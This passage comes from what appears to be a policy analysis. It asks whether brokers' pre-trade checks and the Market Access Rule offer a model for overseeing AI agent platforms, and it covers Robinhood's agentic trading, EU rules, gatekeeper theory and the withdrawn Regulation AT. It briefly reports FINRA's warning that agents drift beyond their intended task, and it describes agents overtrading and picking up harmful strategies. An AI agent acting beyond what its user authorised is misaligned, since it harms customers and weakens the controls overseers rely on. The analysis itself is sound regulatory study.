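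The researchers' explanation depends on how market makers lose money to faster traders. Suppose a market maker offers shares at $50.05, and news makes them worth $50.10. A fast trader who buys before the market maker can change the offer gains 5 cents a share at the market maker's expense. Market makers cover such losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for everyone.

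The new checks slowed orders and drove some of the fastest strategies out of the market. According to the study's *Internet Appendix to “Unfiltered Market Access and Liquidity”*, the share of trades made between 100 and 200 microseconds after a new best price appeared fell by 2.1 percentage points, while the share made after more than 900 microseconds rose by 2.5 points. Market makers had more time to update their prices and lost less to faster traders.

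The number of quotes fell by about 24% and the number of trades by about 15%. The average cost of a trade, measured as the gap between its price and the midpoint of the best buying and selling prices, also fell by 0.004 percentage points from about 0.067% of the share price. That is a reduction of about 6%, or 40 cents on a $10,000 trade. Market makers' earnings per trade did not change detectably, so the benefit went to the people trading with them.

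Chakrabarty and colleagues ran several checks on the result:

- They repeated the analysis around November 30, 2012, when no rule changed, and found no significant effect. The 2011 result is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary end-of-year pattern.
- They looked at July 2011, when the rest of the rule took effect, and found no similar improvement. This suggests that the credit and capital checks made the difference.
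- They compared 80 of the medium and small US stocks with 80 Canadian stocks of similar size that did not trade in the United States. A rougher estimate of trading costs fell by 0.26 percentage points in the US group and 0.09 in the Canadian one. Some of the raw US improvement may therefore have had other causes, but costs fell more where the rule applied.

These results are good evidence that the checks did not make trading more expensive overall. They only partly address an objection from Adam Afshar, chief executive of the AI-based trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments. In Markets Media's *Market Access Rule Debated*, he warned of a "two-tier market" in which brokers trade fast and their customers trade more slowly. The study shows that the checks slowed some traders but does not compare brokers with customers.

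The study also measured the cost of ordinary trading, not the number of accidents. Knight's router failed six months after the period the study covers, while the full rule was in force. The saving might not carry over to AI agents, because it came from slowing traders who were competing over fractions of a millisecond. A shopkeeper's agent is not in that kind of race with the wholesaler.

### Which reviews an agent platform could copy

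An agent platform could adopt most of the internal review without a new law. It could list its controls, test them every year, and have a senior executive sign the results. For the shopkeeper's purchasing agent, testers could use a dummy account to order ten thousand crates. They could then order ten crates and amend the order to ten thousand, since Cowen and Citadel Securities both failed to apply price checks to some changed orders. They could also switch off the price feed and check that the platform holds back any order it cannot value.

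The platform could stress test its controls at twice their peak load. It could also have someone outside the monitoring team read a random sample of closed alerts. If staff had closed most of 150,000 alerts without investigating them, a reviewer reading a random 200 would almost certainly discover this in an afternoon or two.

An outside auditor could repeat these tests and would have less reason to overlook a bad result. But if the platform chooses and pays the auditor, it can limit what the auditor sees or hire a more agreeable one next year. The platform may also keep the findings private.

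Some checks, such as comparing firms with each other, need a supervisor with legal power to examine the platforms. Because ESMA and national regulators looked at many firms at once, they could see that practices diverged. Agent platforms could share their results voluntarily, but those with the worst results would have the most reason not to.

A supervisor is also better placed to investigate a customer the platform wants to keep. It can demand records the platform would prefer not to show and compare them with complaints from other companies.

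Finally, somebody has to go back and check that promised repairs were made. If FindKnowDo's account is correct, Cowen's regulators had the power to do this and still let the faults continue for years, so legal power is not enough unless regulators use it regularly. Large customers could do some of the checking themselves. A chain with 5,000 shops could refuse to use a platform unless its own auditors could return and repeat the tests, but a single shopkeeper would lack the bargaining power to do so.

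## What happens when brokers let customers' AI agents trade

Brokers began connecting AI agents to customers' accounts in early 2026, so the rules on customers' algorithms now have to cover software that takes instructions in ordinary English and decides for itself how to carry them out. Robinhood, a large US broker for small investors, has published its disclosures and much of the technical detail.

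### How an agent connects to Robinhood

Robinhood (2026) launched a trial version of its Agentic Trading service on May 27, for shares only. Customers connect an agent from an outside AI company through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI models use other companies' services. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the customer adds Robinhood's connection address to an AI app such as Claude or ChatGPT, logs in to approve the connection, and opens a separate "Agentic account". Only customers who already have an ordinary individual account in good standing can do this.

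The agent can trade only in the Agentic account, so a mistake should cost the customer no more than the money deposited there. But it can see the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts, even if the customer deposits only a small amount as an experiment. Robinhood warns that this data leaves its security environment once the customer shares it with an AI company.

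According to Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, an agent can use the connection to look up prices, simulate an order to get warnings about it, place an order, and cancel an open order. Simulating and placing an order are separate actions. The warnings are soft blocks, but they go to the agent, and the customer may never see them unless the agent passes them on.

At launch, Robinhood said agents would show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate", but customers could also tell an agent to trade without asking. A preview that depends on the agent is weaker than an approval step in the broker's own systems, because an agent that misunderstands its instructions might skip it. Robinhood has since been adding an approval setting, though Finder, a comparison site that earns money from referrals, reports that some customers with outside agents did not yet have it. Robinhood is stricter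 with its own AI assistant. Under Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, the assistant fills in an order, but the order isn't placed until the customer taps a confirmation button.

Customers get a notification after every trade, can watch the agent's activity live, and can disconnect it with one tap. But disconnecting an agent may not cancel its orders. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered only employees testing an agent built into the app, disabling the agent stopped new instructions but did not cancel orders Robinhood had already received. Anyone who disconnects an agent in a hurry would be wise to check for open orders.

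### Take-up, and what other brokers offer

By early July, Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts, according to The Information. In September, Robinhood reported about 200,000 customers with such accounts and more than $1.6 billion of trades, according to Finder. That is less than 1% of its customers, with an average of about $8,000 of trading each. Some customers appeared to use the accounts mostly for research, so the average among those who trade is probably higher.

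These are small sums for the stock market. Citigroup's London trader sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake in under 15 minutes, nearly as much as all of Robinhood's agents had traded in about four months. A single retail agent is unlikely to disrupt trading in a large company's shares, although it might move the share price of a very small one.

Robinhood now also offers agents inside its own app. According to its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, customers choose a model and set controls, and approvals are on by default. Robinhood has a larger role with these agents because it supplies the tools and the interface as well as the account and the connection, which are all it supplies for an outside agent. In the employee contract, Robinhood called the test version a "first-party experience", although another company provided the model.

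Other firms differ in whose AI they allow. According to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026), the broker Public began rolling out its agents on March 31, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on June 11, and SoFi launched a service called Composer in late June. Public and SoFi keep the AI inside their own apps, and Composer carries out strategies that the customer has reviewed. Webull accepts outside agents, as Robinhood does, and also lets them trade futures.

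Adoni adds ThinkMarkets, IG Group and eToro to the list. He also reports that MetaQuotes and Spotware, which supply trading software to many brokers, have their own connectors. A small broker can therefore offer agent trading without building much of the technology, and it may not have thought much about the controls.

### What "solely responsible" can settle

A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni in August that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what the agents do. Robinhood's customer disclosures instead state that the customer is "ultimately responsible" for the agent's trades and assumes all the risk, and that the company is not responsible for losses from an agent's decisions.

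Suppose a customer holds $4,000 of shares and tells an agent to sell half. The agent misreads the instruction and sells everything, and the shares then rise 10%. The customer has missed a $200 gain on the half they meant to keep, and under these terms cannot expect Robinhood to pay for it. Sophie Gerber, who co-founded the regulatory reporting company TRAction, told Adoni that an agent's trades would very likely count as valid, even under brokers' current terms.

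The result could be different if the broker made the mistake. If the agent placed one order and the broker's systems sent it twice, the second trade would not come from the agent's decision, so the disclaimer would not obviously cover it.

These terms do not bind the SEC or FINRA, which are not parties to the contract. Section 29(a) of the US Securities Exchange Act also voids any contract term that waives compliance with the Act or the rules under it. If a customer signed a statement that the broker need not look for manipulation, the broker would still have to do so.

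Robinhood also says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. That doesn't necessarily break US rules, which mostly require brokers to control orders and supervise trading, not to inspect the customer's software. A broker could leave the agent alone and still check every order it sends, but it would break the rules if it also failed to monitor the trading. Christiana Aristidou, the lawyer Adoni interviewed, made the same point about market abuse, saying that "the AI did it" is "not a defence to inadequate surveillance."

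#### Bad trades and bad orders

The Market Access Rule protects the market from disorderly orders and brokers from debts that could ruin them, but it does not insure customers against bad trades. The table applies this to invented examples in which the customer's contract has terms like Robinhood's.

| What the agent does | Who loses money first | What the rules require of brokers |
|---|---|---|
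| Puts the whole $3,000 balance into a share that then falls | The customer | Nothing that would prevent it, unless the broker recommended the share |
| Repeats a $50 order 60 times by mistake | The customer | Reasonable checks for duplicate orders |
| Places and cancels orders to move a price | Other traders | Surveillance for manipulation |
| Trades with borrowed money that the customer cannot repay | The broker | A credit limit |

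A separate account reduces the financial risk because the deposit acts as a credit limit. An agent with $3,000 and no ability to borrow cannot run up a debt like the one Southwest Securities' customer incurred in 2009.

The deposit does not stop an agent from trading too often, though. Suppose the agent spends the $3,000 on shares and sells them again 100 times in a month, losing 0.1% each time to the gap between buying and selling prices. The customer loses about $285 even if the shares end the month at the price where they started. The agent has never exceeded its balance, and no single order looks like a mistake. Adoni reports that in recent public contests with real money, most AI models lost money and traded too much.

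A daily limit on trades would help, but the Market Access Rule does not require brokers to protect customers from this kind of loss. Brokers that earn money from each trade may also have little reason to set such a limit voluntarily. Aristidou thinks checks on order execution will matter especially if an agent favours products that pay the platform more.

### Which broker the Market Access Rule binds

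The rule applies only to brokers with market access, and many US retail brokers send most of their customers' share orders to wholesalers, large dealers that either fill the orders themselves or pass them on. If a customer's agent orders 20 shares, the rule could apply in different ways:

- **The retail broker sends the order to an exchange under its own identifier.** The rule binds the retail broker.
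- **The retail broker sends it to a wholesaler, which passes it to an exchange.** The rule binds the wholesaler, because it is the firm using its market access.
- **The wholesaler sells the customer 20 of its own shares.** The order never reaches an exchange or alternative trading system, so the rule does not cover that trade.

The rule therefore doesn't cover a retail broker that sends every order through other brokers. A broker that uses several routes must comply for the orders it sends directly to exchanges.

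Robinhood's agent pages do not describe how it routes these orders, but they show that more than one Robinhood company is involved. Customers in the United States deal with Robinhood Financial, and its affiliate Robinhood Securities clears the trades. For UK customers, Robinhood says that Robinhood Securities also routes and executes orders. If Robinhood Securities used its own exchange membership for an agent's order, the rule would bind it, not the company that dealt with the customer.

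This arrangement could leave the rule's checks with the firm that knows least about the agent. The retail broker can see that an order came through the agent connection, which customer it belongs to, and what else is in the account. The wholesaler may see only an order from the retail broker. It could stop an order for 20 million shares, but it might have no reason to question the sixtieth order for $50. The exception for customers that are brokers would let the wholesaler assign some regulatory checks to the retail broker, but the wholesaler would still be responsible for them.

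#### Duties that apply by any route

A US retail broker has other duties, whether or not it has market access:

- **Supervision.** FINRA requires its members to supervise their business with a system reasonably designed to comply with the law. This was the basis of FINRA's case over the 150,000 surveillance alerts.
- **Best execution.** The broker must use reasonable diligence to get customers a good price, including when it chooses a wholesaler.
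- **Identity and money laundering.** It must know who its customer is and look for suspicious activity.
- **Records and privacy.** It must keep records of orders and safeguard customers' information.
- **Regulation Best Interest.** If the broker recommends an investment to a retail customer, it must put the customer's interests ahead of its own.

Much of the oversight here comes from the duty to supervise, because it covers trades that the Market Access Rule doesn't. The duty is less specific than the rule and doesn't require a broker to block a duplicate order before sending it, so two brokers could reasonably set up quite different controls for agents.

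Whether Regulation Best Interest applies depends on who made the recommendation. If a customer's own copy of ChatGPT suggests a share and Robinhood only carries out the order, it is hard to say that Robinhood recommended anything. The argument that Robinhood made no recommendation is weaker for an agent inside its app, particularly if Robinhood chose the agent's data sources and tools.

### When a retail client's agent falls under the EU rules

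ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer sets even one parameter of an order, so an agent that decides when to buy is trading algorithmically. If the customer chooses the share, quantity, price and timing, and the agent only enters the order, the trading probably isn't algorithmic. Adoni reports that Aristidou likewise thinks current rules could cover agents that decide the price, quantity, timing or order type.

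A private customer does not take on an investment firm's duties by using such an agent, because MiFID II places its algorithmic trading requirements on firms. It is less clear when those duties apply to the broker. If only one firm in a chain is authorised, ESMA makes that firm responsible for the algorithm, which suggests that the broker might have to comply. But ESMA was addressing chains of firms, so its position may not apply when the customer is a person using an AI app at home.

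Most retail customers do not have direct electronic access (DEA). A separate EU regulation, 2017/565, excludes clients who cannot choose the exact fraction of a second at which an order enters the market and how long it stays there. Someone using an ordinary trading app has no such control, because the broker receives the order and decides when to send it on. Connecting an agent to the same service does not change this. A customer who trades a contract for difference (a bet on a price) directly with the broker also has no DEA, because the order does not go to a trading venue.

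The rules on vetting DEA clients, limiting their orders and reassessing them every year will therefore usually not apply to retail agents. They would apply if a broker connected an agent directly to an exchange under the broker's trading code. In either case, the EU's Market Abuse Regulation requires firms that professionally arrange or execute trades to detect and report suspicious orders.

The outcome is similar to the American one. The strictest access rules were written for professional traders with fast connections. A retail agent that uses an ordinary broker's systems may fall outside those rules, though the broker still has more general duties.

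### What officials have said so far

Shortly before Robinhood's launch, SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He thought it was a mistake to assume that AI needs an entirely new set of rules. He praised the SEC's approach to electronic markets in the 1990s, when it gave new trading systems room to develop and wrote a tailored rule for them later. This suggests that he would prefer to watch agent trading for a while before writing rules specific to it.

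On June 23, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives sent Atkins 13 questions and asked for answers by July 31. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the letter, asked whether the SEC had approved agent trading in advance and whether it required any safeguards, such as limits on order size or records of what agents did. They also asked whether a customer's choice to use an outside agent could "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker's obligations, including Regulation Best Interest, supervision, best execution and recordkeeping.

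The lawmakers urged the SEC to revisit the issues behind its 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' predictive software, which the agency withdrew in 2025. They also asked when an AI developer would have to register as a broker or investment adviser, and whether the SEC needed new powers from Congress.

The SEC does not seem to have replied publicly. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (2026), a post on the personal blog elmerdata.ai, reported finding no reply by August 13. The blog is weak evidence that there was no public reply, and the SEC could have replied privately. The signatories are in the minority party, so they had little power to compel an answer.

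In October the SEC's examiners published their priorities for the coming year. They will keep testing how brokers comply with Regulation Best Interest and anti-money-laundering rules, according to *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026). These reviews could cover brokers whose own AI tools recommend investments.

FINRA's December 2025 annual report was its first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA discussed them again in its report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026. According to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026), a quarter of FINRA's members now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended task and that their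 errors can build on one another. It suggested giving agents narrow access to systems, keeping detailed logs, and making clear who has authority to shut them down.

FINRA also suggested that brokers keep the AI agents they use in their own work away from systems for trading, payments and account changes. This is not a warning against customers' agents, which exist to trade. But a broker that followed the advice and let customers' agents trade would, awkwardly, keep out its own agent, which it can test and configure, while admitting thousands that it has never examined.

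The same FINRA report described a notable increase in thieves using stolen logins to take over brokerage accounts, sometimes to push up the price of small companies' shares. An agent connection could give thieves another way in, because someone who took control of a customer's AI app might be able to trade through the agent without knowing the customer's Robinhood password.

In the EU, ESMA's February briefing applies investment firms' existing duties on testing and self-assessment to AI. Aristidou says the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has no separate category for agents and does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. She expects that brokers will have to assess the software that connects agents under DORA, the EU's regulation on financial firms' resilience to computer failures and attacks. Adoni thinks neither ESMA nor the AI Act has properly addressed agent trading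 yet.

### Whether agents need rules of their own

A broker's duties still apply when software writes the order, so ThinkMarkets' chief executive, Nauman Anees, overstated the case when he told Adoni that "there is no AI governance or rules". The disagreement is over whether those duties are enough.

In *AI Trading Doesn't Need New Rules. It Needs Better Governance*, Bonabi (2026) argues that existing rules are sufficient for AI trading. Bonabi is a lawyer who founded a compliance software company, so he has a commercial interest in brokers spending money on governance. He points out that retail traders have used automated programs for years, with the customer choosing the strategy and the broker providing access to the market. With AI, the customer describes the strategy in English instead of writing code.

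Before approving such a service, Bonabi would want the broker to be able to reconstruct the customer's instruction, the AI's interpretation of it, and the resulting order. He would also ask what happens if the model is unavailable, or if an update makes the same request produce a different trade. He considers these ordinary questions that brokers already have to answer when supervising a new product.

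His argument depends on the customer still making the investment decision, as he acknowledges. Two of Robinhood's own examples show how much the customer's role can vary. In one, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a particular share whenever its price falls at least 2% in a day. The customer has chosen the share, the amount and the trigger, so an old-fashioned program could do the same job. In the other, the customer asks for a portfolio of little-known companies that supply the AI industry. The agent must choose the companies and how much of each to buy, and the customer may not have heard of any of them.

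Cheng, Granger and colleagues also point out in *Agents Are Not Algorithms* (2026) that a conventional algorithm follows a policy written beforehand, whereas an agent reasons about each decision as it comes up. They tested agents in a simulated market where the agents had to choose which timed offers to accept and then trade out of the resulting positions. More reasoning improved some decisions but took time, and agents sometimes tried to accept offers that had already expired. The agents became competitive with a conventional algorithm when they only judged the offers and ordinary code handled the calculations and the selling.

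These results are about trading performance, but they also matter for supervision. A broker or customer can test a fixed program on past prices and expect it to follow the same rules tomorrow. An agent may respond differently to the same prices, so a successful test provides less assurance. Limits on orders therefore matter more, because they work without anyone having to predict what the agent will do. But this unpredictability alone does not make the existing limits inadequate.

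Existing law is less clear about advice. *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by Husch Blackwell lawyers on LexBlog, asks whether an autonomous system that recommends or makes trades is giving investment advice under US law. If it is, the legal adviser might be the agent's developer, the company that runs it, or the firm that licenses it to customers. The article also says the law is unsettled on when a firm that builds a path for agents' orders becomes a broker itself. It predicts years of litigation, as happened with cryptocurrency, unless Congress acts.

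Atkins's principle does not resolve this either. As elmerdata.ai points out, it is easy to apply when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. But when a broker provides the account, an AI company provides the model and the customer connects them, each could say that another deployed the agent.

A fairly small rule could deal with part of this problem by making the broker responsible for the connection it offers, including the order limits, the approval setting and the disconnect button, but not for the quality of the model's investment ideas. Brokers already control these features, so they would not have to inspect software they cannot see. The rule would also cover a retail broker that is outside the Market Access Rule because it sends every order to a wholesaler. The rules on brokers were never meant to answer the larger question of whether an AI company that suggests investments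 should have an adviser's duties.

New rules for individual brokers would do little about the danger of many agents making the same trade, which both the lawmakers and Breeden have raised. Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms, nine of which let customers connect Claude. Suppose a news report leads 200,000 agents to buy $2,000 of the same small company's shares within a few minutes. Each order is affordable and sensibly priced, but they total $400 million. If the customers are spread over nine brokers, no single broker sees the total. Automatic trading pauses could slow the price rise, but only exchanges and regulators, which see orders from many brokers, could work out what had caused it.

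## Whether the broker model can work for other agent platforms

A broker is one example of what Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called a gatekeeper: a private party that can disrupt somebody else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Kraakman, a legal scholar, was thinking of people such as the lawyers and accountants of fraudulent companies. He asked when the law should penalise them for failing to refuse. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions:

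1. The misconduct is serious, and practical penalties do not deter the wrongdoer.
2. The gatekeeper does not have enough reason of its own to prevent the misconduct.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else he could turn to.
4. Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs to innocent people, because a firm that has to police its customers may treat the honest ones worse.

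His conditions concern deliberate wrongdoing, whereas an agent platform would often have to catch mistakes. The first condition can be extended to mistakes, because people who cannot pay for the harm they cause also take too few precautions against accidents (Spier and Van Loo, 2025, *Foundations For Platform Liability*).

Brokers meet the conditions fairly well. A fund with $2 million can lose only $2 million, even if its algorithm does $200 million of damage, so the threat of a penalty will not make it careful enough. Before 2010, brokers' own incentives were also too weak, and some let customers trade with no checks at all. The checks are affordable, since Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trading became slightly cheaper after brokers introduced them.

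The third condition depends on the law. US exchanges may admit only registered brokers, and every broker with market access has the same duty, so a customer should gain little by switching brokers. Some customers still get around a broker's refusal. Samuel Lek turned away one group of traders, and within about a month it was using Avalon to trade through his firm.

### Who gets hurt, and who pays

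Agent platforms meet the first condition only for some harms. If an agent orders 18 crates when the shop needs 10, the wholesaler can bill the shopkeeper, who is easy to find and able to pay, so the law does not need to make the platform responsible. There is a better reason to make it responsible if a user overseas tells an agent to send fraudulent emails to 100,000 people, or if an agent's mistake does more damage than its user could pay for.

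Whether a platform has enough reason to prevent harm depends largely on who the victim is. Spier and Van Loo distinguish a platform's participants from "involuntary bystanders". A platform has some incentive to protect participants, because they may leave if it doesn't. Bystanders cannot leave, so Spier and Van Loo think the case for liability is strongest when bystanders are the victims. In the earlier example of false hotel reservations, the owner who runs 300 agents is a participant and the rival hotels are bystanders, so the argument supports a duty to detect the false reservations more strongly than a duty to stop the owner overspending.

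Some economists doubt that even customers need this kind of protection. Spier and Van Loo discuss an influential argument by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell that buyers already pay more for safer products, so liability adds little except legal costs. Spier and Van Loo reply that this may be true in mature industries with sophisticated consumers and transparent businesses. Agent platforms are not yet such an industry, since a shopkeeper, for example, has no easy way to compare how often different platforms' agents order the wrong thing.

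A broker also has its own money at risk, because it may have to pay for trades that a customer cannot afford. When the shopkeeper's agent orders ten thousand crates, the platform loses a customer at worst. Under Kraakman's second condition, the platform's smaller risk makes a legal duty more necessary, but it also means the platform would start without the credit controls that a sensible broker would want anyway. A law could give the platform a similar stake by making it pay, for example, the first $5,000 of any loss that a reasonable limit would have prevented.

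### Users who can avoid the platform

The most obvious difference from trading is that many people can run an agent without a platform. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained model, and anyone with a suitable computer can run it with free agent software. If platforms had to check every action, people who disliked the checks could host their own agents.

Zittrain describes how this happened with file sharing. Early online services ran through a company that courts could hold responsible, but later programs let users exchange files directly. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company that distributed one of these programs, but according to Zittrain the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software. He expected regulators to turn next to software authors, whom he considered a "less palatable" set of gatekeepers, and ask them to build in ways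 to recall or change programs already installed.

Self-hosting is already a practical concern. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of security failures in the open-source agent software OpenClaw and in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites a CNN report that Moltbook had 1.5 million agents.

Checks that people can avoid may still be worth having if people have no particular wish to avoid them. The shopkeeper does not plan to order ten thousand crates and so has no reason to look for a platform that would allow it. If platforms ran 90% of shopkeepers' agents and their limits stopped 80% of serious ordering mistakes on those platforms, they would prevent 72% of all such mistakes. If the checks were so annoying that a quarter of those shopkeepers left to host their own agents, the share prevented would fall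 to 54%. Fraudsters, however, would leave specifically to avoid the checks, which might stop hardly any of them.

A self-hosted agent may not need a platform, but it still needs the wholesaler's website, a bank or an email provider, and each of those can refuse it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the companies supplying computing power could help oversee large deployments that no platform runs. That might work when somebody rents a data centre to run 10,000 agents, but not when somebody runs one agent on a laptop.

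### A platform with no licence to lose

Brokers have a strong reason to obey regulators, who can revoke the licences they need to do business. Most agent platforms need no licence. A small platform that caused a large loss could close, leave its victims unpaid, and reopen under another name. It might therefore be as hard to deter as the users it was supposed to police.

Legislators could require platforms to register. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act, which would create a federal framework for consumer-facing agents, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026). For registration to work, a regulator would also need the power to suspend platforms, since Lek Securities responded to the threat of losing access after years of warnings had failed.

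Large services could make a similar threat without a new law. If a major bank refused connections from platforms that could not stop their agents on request, most platforms would probably add a way to do so. A small wholesaler does not have enough influence to force that change.

### Seeing an action and judging it

A platform can usually see more than a broker can. Chan and colleagues note that the firm operating an agent can generally see everything the agent produces, while an outside service sees only the part that concerns it. The operator can in principle also see the user's instructions, though it may choose not to keep them to protect privacy.

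But seeing an action is easier than judging it. According to Zittrain, Kraakman distinguished "bouncers", who turn people away on simple grounds, from "chaperones", who know their clients well enough for more complex monitoring. A bouncer can enforce a limit on order size, but it takes a chaperone to decide whether an email gives away a supplier's confidential price. Zittrain thought operators of online bulletin boards would face this difficulty if they had to screen for defamation, because they would have to assess whether users' posts were true.

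Kraakman's fourth condition is therefore hardest to meet for harms that nobody can express as a number in advance. A platform might check a million payments against a limit for almost nothing, but reading a million emails carefully would be expensive even if another AI model did it.

A platform can reduce the work of oversight by controlling what an agent is allowed to do instead of judging each thing it does. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) makes this argument about trading. An agent that can only read information may leak it but cannot place an order, whereas an agent with permission to trade creates financial risk even if its predictions are the same. The paper therefore recommends attaching controls to the agent's authority, such as a list of the instruments it may trade. Likewise, a platform can deny an agent permission to delete the shopkeeper's lease without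 understanding the lease.

Other writers have mostly borrowed individual tools from trading. Rashie focuses on pre-trade checks, and Breeden on kill switches and circuit breakers. Chan and colleagues mention trading algorithms as an example of automated programs that regulators already oversee. None of them tests whether a broker's overall responsibility would suit a firm outside finance.

#### Punishing the firm that looks

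A badly designed duty could discourage platforms from monitoring their customers' agents at all. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases from the 1990s. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a distributor, so it was not liable for a newsletter it had no reason to know was defamatory. In 1995 another court held Prodigy, a rival service, to the stricter standard for publishers because it screened its users' messages. A service could therefore reduce its legal risk by screening less. Congress overrode the Prodigy decision the following year.

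A rule that made agent platforms liable only for harms they had noticed would repeat the mistake in the Prodigy case by discouraging platforms from looking for harms. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem by requiring brokers to check customers' orders.

### Lawful customers and small platforms

Liability can also make a platform too cautious. Suppose that in a year a platform earns $60 from each customer, and one customer in a thousand does harm for which the platform must pay $100,000. The expected cost is $100 per customer, so if the platform cannot tell which customer is dangerous, it will refuse all thousand, including the 999 who would do no harm.

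This calculation assumes that the platform pays for every harm. Under a rule like the American one, it would be at fault only if its controls were unreasonable. If good controls cost $20 a customer, the platform would still keep $40 a customer and have no reason to turn the thousand away. Spier and Van Loo argue more generally that worries about discouraging innovation should influence the choice between strict and fault-based liability, and the size of damages, but should not rule out liability.

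Even a fault-based rule could lead platforms to avoid groups that look risky, such as new businesses or customers in certain countries. *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) criticises the older theory for focusing on misconduct by the people at the gate and paying little attention to their rights. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) warns that badly designed duties can give firms "unaccountable authority" over others. A platform should therefore at least have to give a rejected customer a reason and a way to appeal. Brokers' rules offer little help here, because they deal much more with blocking bad orders than with ensuring that good customers get access.

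Cunningham's *Beyond Liability* proposes rewarding gatekeepers that do their job well, partly because the threat of liability can make them unwilling to do it. For instance, a regulator could examine a platform less often if its controls repeatedly passed outside tests.

Small platforms would also find oversight harder to afford, because much of its cost is fixed. A monitoring team that costs $2 million a year adds $2 per customer for a platform with a million customers and $200 for one with 10,000. Platforms could share the expense by buying controls from an independent supplier, as brokers do. Legislators could also base the duty on what an agent is authorized to do, so that a small platform whose agents only read public web pages would have very little to do.

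### Making the user responsible

Some alternatives are simpler than the broker model, and the simplest is to hold users responsible for their own agents. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) supports this with agency law, the law about people who act on someone else's behalf. If the person giving the instructions could keep the gains from good deals and disown the bad ones, nobody could safely deal with the agent. A wholesaler, for example, needs to know that an order from a shopkeeper's agent counts as the shopkeeper's order. Robinhood's terms also hold users responsible for their agents, according to LexBlog.

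This is a convincing answer to who should pay the wholesaler, but not to who should prevent the next mistake, because the user may be asleep when it happens or may not understand the software. *Operational Agency* adds that an agent on a network like Moltbook could pick up a harmful strategy from thousands of other agents, in which case nobody could trace the harm to any one person's choices.

The shopkeeper and the platform could both be responsible, as in trading. The shopkeeper could owe the wholesaler for the crates, and the platform could answer to a regulator for having no order limit.

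### Regulation AT, an attempt to regulate the algorithm's owner

US futures regulators once tried to put duties directly on the firms whose algorithms were trading. In December 2015 the CFTC (2015) proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). In its data, which covered roughly the previous two years, algorithms took part in more than 60% of futures trading. Many of these algorithms belonged to firms, including some of the fastest traders, that traded their own money and were not registered with the CFTC.

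The CFTC had already required futures brokers since 2012 to screen orders automatically against risk limits. Regulation AT would have added duties for the traders themselves, who would have had to run their own pre-trade controls, meet standards for testing and monitoring their algorithms, and send compliance reports to exchanges.

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) singles out three provisions:

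- Some traders would have had to register even though they neither held customers' money nor acted as intermediaries.
- Registered traders would have had to give the CFTC their source code without a subpoena.
- Exchanges, brokers and others would have had to install risk controls that the CFTC specified in detail.

JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles* calls the first two the most serious flaws. A trading firm's source code contains its strategy, which may be the most valuable thing it owns. The CFTC revised the proposal in November 2016, but the changes did little to satisfy the industry. The agency withdrew the whole plan in June 2020.

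The CFTC instead proposed three principles for exchanges. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, exchanges would have to adopt rules for their participants to prevent and limit disruptions, apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The commissioners voted four to one to propose the principles, and the CFTC adopted them that December. According to a critical statement that the CFTC (2020) printed with the withdrawal, the principles were hardly new, because an existing regulation already required exchanges to have risk controls.

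Regulating owners may still be possible despite Regulation AT's failure. MiFID II places duties on investment firms that trade with their own algorithms, as well as on brokers. American traders objected to what the CFTC demanded at least as much as to whom it chose to regulate.

Regulating owners directly would be even harder for AI agents, though. The CFTC wanted to register trading firms, whereas the owners of agents could include millions of shopkeepers. A regulator might reasonably register a company that runs 10,000 agents, but not everyone who runs a single agent.

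The dispute over source code also points to an advantage of the broker model, which is that a broker can reject an order for five million shares without knowing the strategy behind it. An agent platform could likewise enforce a spending limit without reading the AI model's code or a company's confidential instructions, and a regulator could test that limit without seeing them either.

### Making the connected service responsible

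The CFTC's replacement relied on exchanges. For an AI agent, the equivalent of an exchange is the service it acts on. The best argument for relying on services is that nobody can avoid them. A self-hosted agent buying crates still has to order them from a wholesaler. Some services, such as banks, are already licensed, know their customers' past behaviour, and have long experience of blocking suspicious transactions.

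Most services are less well suited to the job than futures exchanges. There are only a few such exchanges, but an agent might use any of thousands of shops and websites, and each would need its own controls. The wholesaler would also profit from selling ten thousand crates, so it has less reason than the platform to ask whether the shopkeeper wants them. It also cannot see that the agent has just placed the same order with three competitors.

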